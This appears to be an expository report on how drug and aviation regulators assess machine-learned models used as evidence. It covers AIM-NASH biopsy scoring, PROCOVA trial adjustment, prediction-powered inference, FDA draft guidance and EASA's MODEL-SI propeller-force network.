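Whether an impurity is mutagenic is the same question for every drug, and a standard laboratory test defines the answer. Thousands of test results were already available for training, and thousands more were confidential, so they could serve as a blind test. Aircraft makers and reactor designers rarely have this much data on a single question. The closest case is the boiling limit in reactors, but the public measurements of it come from plain tubes.

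The harm from a wrong prediction also depends on the dose of the impurity, which is normally small. Regulators cannot limit the harm from a broken aircraft wing in the same way. A reactor has further barriers against releasing radioactive material, but regulators would not accept fuel damage just because those barriers should hold.

When a program predicts that an impurity may be mutagenic, the drug maker can usually resolve the concern by running a fairly cheap test that takes days, or by removing more of the impurity. Aircraft seat makers can similarly fall back on a sled test, but there is no such fallback for a large pipe break in a working reactor.

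The two-program rule would be harder to transfer to aviation than it looks, because two learned models of the same new aircraft would probably depend on the same few wind-tunnel and flight tests, making their agreement weak evidence. One advantage of aviation is that investigators can often trace a crash to its cause and correct the model responsible. If a missed mutagen caused a few extra cancers decades later, probably nobody would connect them with the medicine.

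## Machine-read biopsies and predicted outcomes in clinical trials

Learned models can affect the evidence that a medicine works, as well as the evidence about its impurities. Regulators have qualified two such tools, which means they have agreed in advance that drug makers may use them in trials for a stated purpose. AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies, and PROCOVA uses a forecast of each patient's outcome to make the comparison between drug and placebo more precise.

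### Scoring a liver biopsy

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, called NASH until 2023) is a liver disease in which fat buildup causes inflammation and scarring. It can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. In trials of MASH drugs, pathologists examine biopsies and score four features: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. The scores help determine who enters the trial and whether a patient has improved. A typical goal is to reduce scarring by at least one point without worsening the other features.

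Pathologists often disagree about these scores. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists who read the same slides gave the same score 70% of the time for fat and 45% for inflammation. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024) nevertheless describes manual scoring as the gold standard for these trials.

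Scoring errors can hide a drug's benefit. Suppose 30% of patients improve on a drug and 15% on placebo. If pathologists recognise 80% of the patients who improved and wrongly count 10% of the others as improved, the trial will show improvement in 31% of patients on the drug and 20.5% on placebo. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5, and the company needs more than twice as many patients to detect it. To reduce such errors, many trials use two expert readers and a third who settles disagreements. AIM-NASH is meant to let a single pathologist do this work.

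PathAI, a company in Boston, built the tool in two stages. It first trained neural networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide, using 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. It then trained further networks to convert the pattern of labels into the four scores, using scores from 10 pathologists. Because these pathologists did not always agree, the networks also estimated each one's tendency to score high or low, and they leave that estimate out when scoring a new slide. This removes individual tendencies but not a bias that all ten share.

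### Agreement with expert panels

PathAI tested the tool on slides from trials it had not used in training, then locked the model and began formal validation. The final study included 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. Panels of two experts, with a third to break ties, supplied the reference scores. Separately, at least three other pathologists read each biopsy unaided, and one pathologist scored it with AIM-NASH.

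PathAI measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average difference between two sets of scores) / (average difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two readers differ by 0.4 stages on average, and chance would produce an average difference of 1.2, kappa is 0.67. The table lists each method's agreement with the reference panels.

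| Feature | Pathologist unaided | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

To pass, pathologists using the tool could score no more than 0.1 below unaided pathologists on agreement with the panels. They passed on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two on which pathologists disagree most. The tool made almost no difference for fat and scarring.

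A single unaided pathologist is a fairly easy standard for a tool meant to replace a panel. EMA raised this point, and PathAI responded by combining the unaided readings into a second panel. The two panels agreed with each other slightly more than the tool's users agreed with the reference panel, but the difference was within the margin.

The reference scores are expert opinions. No instrument can measure the "true" grade of ballooning in the way that a sled test can check a seat model. Patients' later health is a more independent check. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, finer-grained scores from the tool predicted how long patients with advanced scarring would go before their disease progressed. This is encouraging, but regulators qualified the tool for the usual whole-number scores, not the finer-grained ones.

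The tool is much more consistent than people are. PathAI (2025) advertises it as "100% repeatable", which is true if it processes the same image twice. It gave the same score 93 to 96% of the time when technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, and 85 to 91% of the time when three laboratories scanned them. A consistent program can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same mistake.

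The evidence is weakest for mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies in the final study had no scarring, because MASH trials mostly enrol sicker patients. For separating patients with little or no scarring (stages 0 and 1) from the rest, kappa was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it, and the uncertainty in the difference extended beyond the 0.1 margin. Pathologists using the tool recognised 9 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 scarring than unaided readers did, but correctly excluded fewer of the others, by a similar amount. A trial for patients at those stages would therefore admit more ineligible patients if it used the tool.

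PathAI also missed a target in a separate study of the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool found each feature. Experts judged the ballooning overlay adequate 87% of the time, but the lower end of the uncertainty range was 83%, below the required 85%. EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed but accepted the overlays because pathologists also examine the slide themselves.

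### The pathologist's responsibility

EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025. The opinion describes AIM-NASH as "an aid to a single central pathologist", who confirms that the sample is usable, looks for other abnormalities and accepts or rejects each score. Drug makers may use the tool to select patients and measure outcomes in mid- and late-stage (phase 2 and 3) trials.

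On 8 December 2025, FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. It stated that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". The agency based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists do. According to PathAI, which now calls the product AIM-MASH AI Assist, drug makers can use it for the qualified purpose without resubmitting the evidence for the tool.

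The pathologist has limited influence on the score. Under the procedure that EMA reviewed, a pathologist whose own score is within one point of the tool's accepts the tool's score. If the difference is two points or more, the pathologist rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the case. In the final study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15 to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two in fewer than 2%. Many trials are trying to detect a one-stage improvement in scarring, which is no larger than the difference pathologists accept.

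The rule is meant to reduce the effect of pathologists' individual habits, and it does. When several pathologists used the tool on the same slides, their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.9 for every feature. But they agreed largely because they had accepted the same machine score, so their agreement is weak evidence that the score was right. The pathologist is a better safeguard against problems the tool wasn't trained on, such as a damaged sample, an unfamiliar stain or a different liver disease.

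Random allocation of patients gives better protection against a false result. The tool is not given information about who received the drug, so its mistakes should be about equally common in both groups. Like the errors in the earlier example, they then make a real effect look smaller rather than create one. This protection would fail if a drug changed the appearance of liver tissue in a way that caused the tool to misread it, without improving the disease.

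To look for such problems, PathAI rescored several completed trials using the tool without a pathologist. In a trial of the drug resmetirom, the tool's scores showed a clear drop in disease activity in 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% by the original pathologist's scores. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the tool's scores showed a statistically significant effect. EMA found that rescoring had changed results in both directions and saw no sign of systematic bias. The pegbelfermin result is hard to interpret because the tool may have detected a benefit that the pathologists missed or indicated one that did not exist.

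### Locking the version

EMA's opinion applies only to the locked version of AIM-NASH. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug maker that uses a later version must document every change, including minor ones, in its marketing application. After major changes, PathAI may have to apply for qualification again. EMA was also concerned that small changes could add up. The American reactor rule addresses this problem by requiring owners to total the sizes of all their corrections.

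Locking the model means that the version in use is the one PathAI tested, so the evidence still applies. It also discourages improvements, such as retraining on more cases of mild disease, because a better model would need new validation.

A locked model can still become less accurate if its inputs change, for example because laboratories adopt new stains or trials recruit different kinds of patients. EMA restricts the tool to one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2, but nobody can fix every condition this way. In one validation study, PathAI attributed less consistent scarring scores to old, faded slides. The company plans to compare the tool's scores with expert consensus during future trials and to investigate significant shifts. EMA supports this plan but notes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory method for managing the gradual decline in AI models' performance.

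### Forecasts that make a trial more precise

EMA calls its opinion on AIM-NASH the first on an AI-based method. However, it had already qualified PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), which Unlearn.AI developed to use machine-learned forecasts, in September 2022. EMA presumably did not count PROCOVA because the agency had qualified a statistical procedure rather than a particular model.

The developer first trains a model on records of past patients who received a placebo or standard care. For each person in a new trial, the model then predicts how they would do without the new drug, using only information collected before treatment. The trial still randomises patients and measures everyone's outcome. At the end, statisticians fit:

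*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cM* + error

*Y* is the patient's outcome, *M* is the forecast, *T* is 1 for patients who received the drug and 0 for the others, and *b* is the drug's estimated effect.

The forecast helps because patients' outcomes differ for reasons unrelated to the drug. If *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes within each group, adjusting for the forecasts multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, so about 300 patients with forecasts give the same precision as 400 without them.

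| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Patients needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 400 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |

Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Randomized Trial Estimates via Linear Adjustment for a Prognostic Score*, estimate that realistic models can reduce the size of a trial by 10 to 30%.

### Why a bad forecast does little harm

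The fitted effect can also be written as:

*b* = (difference in average outcome) − *c* × (difference in average forecast)

Random allocation makes the average forecast the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, however good or bad the model is. The second term therefore corrects for those differences and does not systematically favour the drug.

Suppose patients on the drug improve by 6 points and those on placebo by 4. The model had forecast 3.5 points for the drug group and 3.0 for the placebo group, so the drug group happened to have patients with slightly better prospects. If *c* is 0.8, the estimated effect is 2 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.6 points. If every forecast had been 20 points too high, the difference between the groups' forecasts would still be 0.5 and the estimated effect would not change. If the forecasts were pure noise, the trial data would give a *c* close to zero and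 the adjustment would almost disappear.

A poor model makes a trial less efficient, especially if the company relied on the model when choosing the trial's size. Suppose the company enrols 300 patients, expecting a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual outcomes and an 80% chance of detecting the drug's benefit. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, that chance falls to about 72%, and if the model is useless, it falls to about 68%. The company may then miss an effective drug, but the risk of approving an ineffective one is the same as in an ordinary trial.

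This protection depends on keeping the placebo group. If the company dropped it and compared treated patients directly with their forecasts, a model that was 2 points too pessimistic would make a drug with no effect look 2 points better than no treatment. The company must also finalize the model before seeing the results and exclude from its inputs anything the treatment could have influenced. EMA's opinion covers trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. Yes-or-no outcomes need more care because, with some common methods, the adjustment changes what the estimated effect means.

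### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

PROCOVA needs a measured outcome for every patient, so it cannot replace measurements. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for cases with many predictions but few measurements. The method averages all the predictions, then uses a small measured sample to correct that average.

The FDA's vial example suits this method if the AI system estimates the volume in every vial and staff measure a few vials themselves. To estimate the average volume:

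estimate = (average of *N* predictions) + (average of measured minus predicted volume in *n* tests)

If the predictions average 5,006 microlitres, but the tested vials contain on average 3 microlitres less than predicted, the corrected estimate is 5,003 microlitres. As long as the tested vials are a random sample, this correction removes the model's average bias, whatever its cause. If the model was trained on the same test results, the correction will probably be too small.

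The variance has two parts:

variance = *s*p² / *N* + *s*e² / *n*

Here *s*p is the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions and *s*e is the spread of the prediction errors. Suppose true volumes have a spread of 10 microlitres, the errors have a spread of 4, and staff test 25 vials. Without the model, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2.0 microlitres. With the model, and enough predictions to make the first part negligible, the standard error is 4/√25, or 0.8. Staff would have to test about 156 vials to get a standard error of 0.8 without the model.

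| Vials with predictions | Standard error (microlitres) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |

The table assumes that the errors are unrelated to the predictions, so the predictions have a spread of about 9.2. Beyond about 1,000 vials, more predictions hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 25 tests.

A bad model can make this simple version less precise than the tests alone. If the model's errors had a spread of 12, the standard error would be at least 2.4. A later version multiplies the predictions by a coefficient estimated from the data, much like *c* in PROCOVA, so that poor predictions have little effect on the estimate.

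The measured cases must represent the whole population. Suppose staff take all 25 measured vials from the morning's production, when the system overestimates by 3 microlitres. In the afternoon the camera lens gets dirty, and the system overestimates by 9. If half of all vials come from each period, the correction should be 6 microlitres but will be only 3. The resulting 3-microlitre error is almost four times the reported standard error, and staff could not detect it from the morning's data. An applicant who tests only small brackets and predicts the strength of large ones would have the same problem.

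A precise average is also weak evidence about rare failures, which usually matter more to aircraft and reactor regulators than the average does. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is half empty and the system mistakes it for a full one. A batch of 10,000 would contain about ten such vials, but there is only a 2.5% chance that 25 random tests would include any. If the staff used the same method to estimate the share of half-empty vials, and neither the predictions nor the tests showed one, the formula would give a rate of zero with a standard error of zero. But 25 tests without a failure only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 11%.

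### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance proposing a general procedure for evidence of this kind. The draft covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs. According to its notice in the Federal Register, the FDA drew on its experience with more than 300 submissions that contained AI and on more than 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers. It asked for comments on the draft by 7 April 2025, particularly on whether the procedure matches industry's experience.

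The table applies the seven steps to a biopsy-scoring tool. This is only an illustration, since the FDA qualified AIM-NASH under a separate programme.

| Step | For a biopsy-scoring tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Has this patient's scarring improved by at least one stage? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The tool proposes a score, and one pathologist accepts or rejects it |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High, if the proposed score usually stands and the result could decide a drug's approval |
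| 4. Plan the evidence | Slides from new trials, panel scores for comparison, and tests of pathologists using the tool |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Score the slides with the locked version |
| 6. Report the results and any departures from the plan | Include missed targets, such as the one for the ballooning overlay |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Accept it, strengthen the evidence, limit its use or reject it |

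The first three steps follow the device standard V&V 40. In one FDA example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after dosing, and the FDA rates it as high risk. It rates the vial system as medium risk because staff also measure a representative sample from each batch. That rating is reasonable if the concern is a batch that is underfilled on average, but it is too low if the concern is an occasional half-empty vial, which a small sample will probably miss.

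Step 4 is the most detailed. The drug maker describes the model's inputs, structure and training, and explains why the data are relevant and reliable. It must keep the test data independent, for instance by taking them from a different clinical trial, and justify any overlap with the development data. It should report every performance figure with a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants the drug maker to evaluate the two together, as PathAI did in its final study. Drug makers can provide less detail for low-risk models.

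If the evidence is inadequate at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, retrain it with more data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or abandon the model. Adding measurements may be the most useful option, because this reduces the model's influence and can also show how wrong the model is.

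The draft's main weakness is that, like V&V 40, it contains no numerical standards. It says that acceptance criteria should be stricter for riskier models, but not how strict, so a company cannot tell from it whether a kappa of 0.42 would be enough. The FDA instead encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency before they do the work.

### Maintaining a model over time

A trial result normally depends on what a model produced at one time, so the FDA can assess a fixed set of outputs. A model used in manufacturing may keep making decisions for years, so the FDA wants the company to monitor its performance continually and to plan in advance how often to check it and what result will trigger retesting. The company keeps the detailed plan in the factory's quality system and summarizes it in its marketing application.

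A change to the model, or to the manufacturing process around it, may require repeating parts of step 4. The company must report to the FDA any changes that affect performance, under existing drug manufacturing rules. It can also propose in its application which future changes it may make without asking first. EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH has no such arrangement, but notes that other jurisdictions were discussing such plans.

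The FDA also mentions models that adapt without human intervention. A company using one has to look for changes that nobody decided to make. Regularly measuring randomly chosen vials would help reveal a shift in the system's average error, whether the model, the camera or the vials caused it.

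## Learned aerodynamic models in aircraft certification

In an aircraft load calculation, an error in a predicted force carries through to the predicted stress in the wing, with no safeguard like the random allocation that limits the harm from a poor forecast in a drug trial. MODEL-SI, a research project that the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) carried out for EASA from late 2022 to 2024, tested a neural network for predicting forces on a drone. The network reproduced simulated propeller forces with an average error of about 3%, but the project produced much less evidence that the simulations matched real propellers.

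### The drone and its propellers

The drone, called Skiron-X, weighs 22 kg and has a wingspan of 5 metres. Four propellers, two in front of the wing and two behind it, lift it like a helicopter. A fifth at the tail pushes it forward until the wing can carry the drone's weight. During this transition, air from the front propellers strikes the wing and the rear propellers. *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, by Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues, reports that the rear propellers then produce less thrust than the front ones at the same rotational speed. The paper describes the physics as about as complex as that of larger electric aircraft that take off vertically.

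The simulation has two main parts. One calculates how the drone flies. The other calculates how it bends and vibrates, and checks for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can grow until the structure breaks. The neural network supplies only the propeller forces, and conventional physics-based models calculate everything else. The network takes in eight numbers (the airspeed, two angles of the airflow and the rotational speeds of the five propellers) and returns the thrust and torque of each propeller.

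### Combining cheap and expensive simulations

The team had three ways to calculate propeller forces. Vaiuso (2024), in *Machine Learning models*, gives the approximate time that each one needs.

| Fidelity | Method | Time per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Treats each propeller separately | A few seconds | 2,006 |
| Mid | DUST, a program that tracks the swirling wakes as moving particles | A few hours | 64, later 116 |
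| High | Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the airflow equations on a fine grid | One week | Too few to train on |

A model can learn the general pattern from the quick, low-fidelity results and correct it with the slower, more accurate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the low-fidelity method gives a rear propeller 20 newtons (N) of thrust at both 10 and 20 metres per second, while DUST gives 18 N and 16 N. The corrections are −2 N and −4 N, so a reasonable estimate at 15 metres per second is 17 N, even without a DUST run at that speed. Co-kriging, an established statistical method, fits a smooth correction of this kind and estimates its uncertainty.

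The team instead used transfer learning. It first trained a network on the low-fidelity cases, from which the network learned roughly how thrust depends on speed and airflow. It then continued the training on the DUST cases, with some layers frozen so that a few dozen new cases could not overwrite everything the network had learned. This approach works only if the low-fidelity method gets the general pattern right. That method ignores wakes, so the network could learn about them only from DUST.

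### How the network reports its uncertainty

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight, so it always gives the same output for the same input. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution, described here by an average and a spread. The MODEL-SI network has 87,466 weights and similar constants, so it has 174,932 adjustable numbers, two for each. To make a prediction, the computer draws a value for every weight, calculates the thrust, and repeats this many times. The average of the results is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the reported uncertainty.

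Suppose five draws give 19.6, 20.3, 20.1, 19.8 and 20.2 N. The prediction is 20 N, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 N. In a flight condition with little training data, the draws might be 15, 22, 18, 25 and 20 N, which give the same prediction but a standard deviation of 3.8 N. Pedrioli and colleagues found larger uncertainty during the transition between hovering and forward flight, and advise users to examine results there more carefully.

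The spread among the draws shows how much uncertainty remains after training, but an error in DUST would affect every draw, just as an error in a reactor code affects all 59 runs.

The reported uncertainty may also fail to grow when the network is wrong. The project's closing presentation, EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), warns that the uncertainty stayed stable even where errors were higher. In the published tables, the combined network's average error rose from 1.8% in June 2024 to 3.06% in November, but its "average confidence" was 97.3% in both months. An applicant could check the uncertainty by counting how often the network's 95% intervals contain results that were not used to train it.

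### What the 3% error measures

| Model | Average error, June 2024 | Average error, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on low-fidelity data | 8.5% | 4.88% |
| Network trained on mid-fidelity data | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Co-kriging | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Network combining both by transfer learning | 1.8% | 3.06% |

The combined network did best in both June and November. But its November lead over co-kriging was under one percentage point, and every model's error had changed by more than that since June. Co-kriging also trained in 4 minutes instead of 55. According to Vaiuso, co-kriging's main drawback was poor accuracy outside the training range and where forces change in complicated ways.

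All these figures compare predictions with simulated forces held back from training, not with measured thrust. For November, the team used cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn.

The average error was at first misleading even as a measure of agreement with the simulations. Vaiuso reports that early models had low errors on the test data but failed when the team checked particular flight conditions by hand. In the DUST cases, some propellers had nearly always turned at similar speeds, so the models had learned false associations between them. A random test set has the same pattern as the training data, so models that make this mistake can still have low errors on it.

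The team then ran 52 more DUST cases, choosing conditions where the Bayesian network was most uncertain. It also added 888 synthetic points by interpolating between existing results, stopping propellers and setting their thrust to zero, or varying one propeller's speed along a known thrust curve. The final model passed the manual checks, but 88% of the 1,004 points in the June dataset were synthetic, and the team drew the test data from that dataset. An interpolated test point can be very close to a training point, which makes it easy to predict correctly.

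### The missing reference data

The team had planned to use high-fidelity CFD as its reference. A faster form of CFD, which replaces each spinning propeller with a disc, proved unsuitable because air often reaches this drone's propellers at an angle. CFD with rotating propellers worked, but it was too slow to build a database in a 20-month project. At a week per case, repeating the 116 DUST cases with it one after another would have taken more than two years.

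The EASA presentation does compare DUST with CFD for the complete drone in one flight condition.

| | DUST | Steady CFD, fine grid | Time-varying CFD, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front propeller thrust | 22.7 N | 27.6 N | 24.9 N |
| Rear propeller thrust | 19.5 N | 22.1 N | 17.8 N |
| Sum of the two | 42.2 N | 49.8 N | 42.7 N |
| Front minus rear | 3.2 N | 5.5 N | 7.1 N |
| Wing force coefficient | 0.373 | 0.267 | 0.282 |

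Compared with the time-varying CFD calculation, DUST is 9% low for the front propeller and 10% high for the rear one. These errors nearly cancel in the sum, so the total looks accurate, but DUST gives less than half the CFD value for the difference between the two propellers. That difference tips the drone's nose up or down and results largely from the wake effects that DUST was supposed to capture. A network that imitated DUST perfectly would have the same error, and its 3% score would not show it.

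The two CFD calculations differ by about 10% for the front propeller and 24% for the rear one, so they are not a secure reference either. Only measured propeller forces could show which prediction is most accurate. The FAA does not accept a seat model validated against another model. If the same rule applied here, none of the errors in the results table would count as validation.

In June, Vaiuso's dataset slide called the DUST cases "high-fidelity samples", but another slide in the same presentation classed DUST as medium fidelity. A reviewer who saw only the dataset slide might think the team had tested the network against its best simulations.

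### Flight tests, loads and flutter

Pedrioli and colleagues flew the drone with accelerometers and strain gauges on board, and used no flight data to train the network. The flights could therefore have provided independent validation, but the team used them only to assess the simulation's qualitative behaviour.

In steady forward flight, the simulation gave nearly the same bending moment at the wing root with and without the network, because the network does not calculate the forces on the wing. Comparing bending moments with flight data is therefore a weak test of the network. The team also compared vibration loads across 14 flight segments, but it had broadly tuned the strength of the simulated gusts to match the measured bending and acceleration. The agreement shows that the model can be calibrated but does not show that it would have predicted the loads.

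The flutter calculation found no instability. The network supplied only the steady propeller thrust, while conventional theory supplied the changing forces on the vibrating wing. Some of the remaining simplifications could be unsafe. According to the closing presentation, ignoring the flexibility of the propeller blades "could be conservative or not", and wakes take a non-negligible time to build up after a propeller changes speed.

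In a simulated transition using the network, the rear propellers had to turn faster than the front ones to produce similar thrust, as the wake effect would require. This trend is plausible, and the low-fidelity method missed it, but the team did not compare its size with measurements.

### Learning assurance

EASA's requirements for machine learning centre on learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and slightly disturbed inputs. EASA developed the approach with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) adds a second V for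 learning, which makes a W. The developer prepares the data, plans the training, trains the model, and evaluates it on separate test data. The developer then transfers the model to the aircraft's computer, checks that it still performs as before, and arranges an independent check of how the data were used.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarises the detailed objectives. The right-hand column shows how the main ones apply to the propeller network.

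| Requirement | For the propeller network |
|---|---|
| Data cover the intended conditions without critical gaps or biases | Vary each propeller's speed independently |
| Every step from raw data to final model is traceable | Record which points are DUST results and which are synthetic |
| Quantified limits on the error for new data | Test on enough independent cases |
| Robustness to small changes in the inputs | Check that a slight change in airspeed does not make the thrust jump |
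| Uncertainties listed and classified | Treat differences between manufactured propellers as aleatory, and missing flight conditions as epistemic |

The third requirement is the hardest. Suppose the network had to predict thrust to within 5%, and all 151 points in a random 15% test set met that tolerance. If the points were independent samples of the conditions in which engineers would use the model, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of new predictions would miss it. But only about 17 of the 151 would be actual DUST results. With 17 successes, they could rule out only a failure rate above about 16%, and that rate would measure disagreement with DUST, not with actual thrust. EASA commissioned a separate project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of assessing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA says the project's final report appeared in May 2024.

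Under EASA's guidance, developers should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and allow for the rest without compromising safety. They address epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, mainly by having enough data and using it well. Pedrioli and colleagues assessed only epistemic uncertainty, so their error bands exclude manufacturing tolerances and variations in materials.

### The proposed guidance

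ZHAW also drafted guidance on using such a model for certification, though it does not represent EASA's position. *Regulation Guidance with AI* (Pedrazzini, Pedrioli et al., 2024) compares the model with EASA's existing methods for showing that a vertical take-off aircraft is free of flutter. It concludes "Everything is gap!" because the methods assume physics-based calculations and do not require any information about machine learning.

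They propose two sets of evidence. The first documents how the developer built the model and follows EASA's learning assurance. The second is a list of tests, including comparing the model with high-fidelity simulations and operational data, testing it under failures and extreme conditions, and having domain experts check the results. They also conclude that developers must validate such a model on high-fidelity data not used in training. MODEL-SI could not do this because it had no high-fidelity database.

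ZHAW's *Case Study Training Material* (2024) proposes a simulation with no final version, which developers keep updating as the aircraft changes and new data arrive. This would be hard to reconcile with a regulator's approval of a fixed model. An applicant could instead lock one version for each submission, as PathAI did with AIM-NASH, and repeat the validation before using the next version.

### Which rules should apply

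Learning assurance was written for AI that runs on an aircraft. A model that only produces certification evidence could instead come under the rules for software tools or those for engineering simulation, and the two sets of rules would catch different mistakes.

Much of learning assurance would transfer well. Its data requirements would have exposed the link between the propeller speeds, which an application domain with a separate range for each speed would not show. Other requirements have little purpose here, because nobody has to explain the network's output to a pilot in flight, record it for accident investigators or fit the network onto a small onboard computer.

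The requirements are also stricter about how the model learns than about whether a simulation that supplied its data is accurate. EASA expects accurate data, but only comparison with measurements can show that simulated data is accurate.

DO-330 is the aviation industry's standard for qualifying software tools, such as compilers and automatic testing programs. A tool generally needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step in developing aircraft software and nobody checks its output. For machine learning, EASA expects developers to qualify their training software if they want credit for it, but prefers them to rely on tests of the finished model. Qualification could show that a program evaluates the propeller network exactly as specified, but not that 22.7 N is the right thrust. A compiler's output can be checked against the programming language's definition, whereas a thrust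 prediction always has some error, and the regulator needs to know how large it is.

The rules for engineering simulation require comparison with physical tests under similar conditions, and they tie the evidence to one use of the model. Researchers are extending these methods to cases where test data are scarce. For example, *Certification by Simulation of an eVTOL* (Favaro, Rylko and Quaranta) varies the uncertain inputs of a simulated aircraft as it slows to a hover, to see whether the prediction that it handles acceptably still holds. Varying the inputs cannot reveal physics missing from the model.

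The simulation rules are therefore the best starting point for a model that only produces evidence, but they need the data, generalisation and uncertainty requirements of learning assurance added. Tool qualification is useful in fewer cases, where nobody examines the software's output. MODEL-SI's proposed guidance combines a documented learning process with comparisons against other data, though it includes more of the onboard rules than a model used only for evidence needs.

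The applicant and the regulator would still have to decide how strict to be about learned predictions. Onboard software receives an assurance level from A to E according to how serious its failure would be, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at the two highest levels, A and B. A missed flutter problem could destroy an aircraft, so applying the same limit to certification evidence would rule out learned flutter predictions. That would be reasonable if the prediction were the only evidence, but too strict if the manufacturer also tested for flutter in flight, because the prediction would then have less influence.

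### Standards first or cases first

EASA is writing general requirements before it approves many applications. Its November 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and a framework it could extend across aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described the first proposal, and a proposed third issue of its technical guidance, to a conference of aviation authorities. Until formal rules exist, EASA can set conditions for individual projects.

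The FAA starts from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and will consider learned AI first. When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the FAA agree on an answer in an issue paper.

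Collins Aerospace used this process for software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who decide whether to follow its advice. The software uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network's design, its training data and the conditions for its use, and submitted test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing compliance. The example is encouraging, but it was easier than MODEL-SI because Collins could presumably run the original algorithm as often as it liked to find the right answer, whereas nobody had a comparable source of correct propeller forces.

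Applicants learn earlier what they will have to show under the European approach, but rules written early may not suit unusual uses. The American approach can adapt to a model that only produces evidence, but a later applicant may learn little from an agreement about a different product.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both authorities could recognise. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers include Airbus Helicopters and Collins, reported that its first release was scheduled for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. They also reported disagreement over the draft, with the FAA concerned that it focused too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. The FAA wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to its inputs and the completeness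 of its data.

The FAA's emphasis suits certification evidence, because a regulator can ask for new predictions and compare them with measurements. But the regulator still needs the development record, because it cannot tell from a finished network whether the developer chose it after trying a hundred versions on the same test data. There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, lists the kinds of evidence needed for onboard models but does not specify how much is sufficient.

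### What authorities have accepted

No aviation authority is publicly known to have accepted a learned model as the primary evidence that an aircraft meets a safety requirement. The Collins agreement concerns a network that is itself the product. MODEL-SI was a research project, and no approval depended on it. At its first workshop, attended by about 70 people, some participants asked whether authorities might accept an AI model with limited flight-test data and whether such a model could predict beyond the tested conditions. *Report on the Stakeholder Workshops* (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024) lists both questions without answers.

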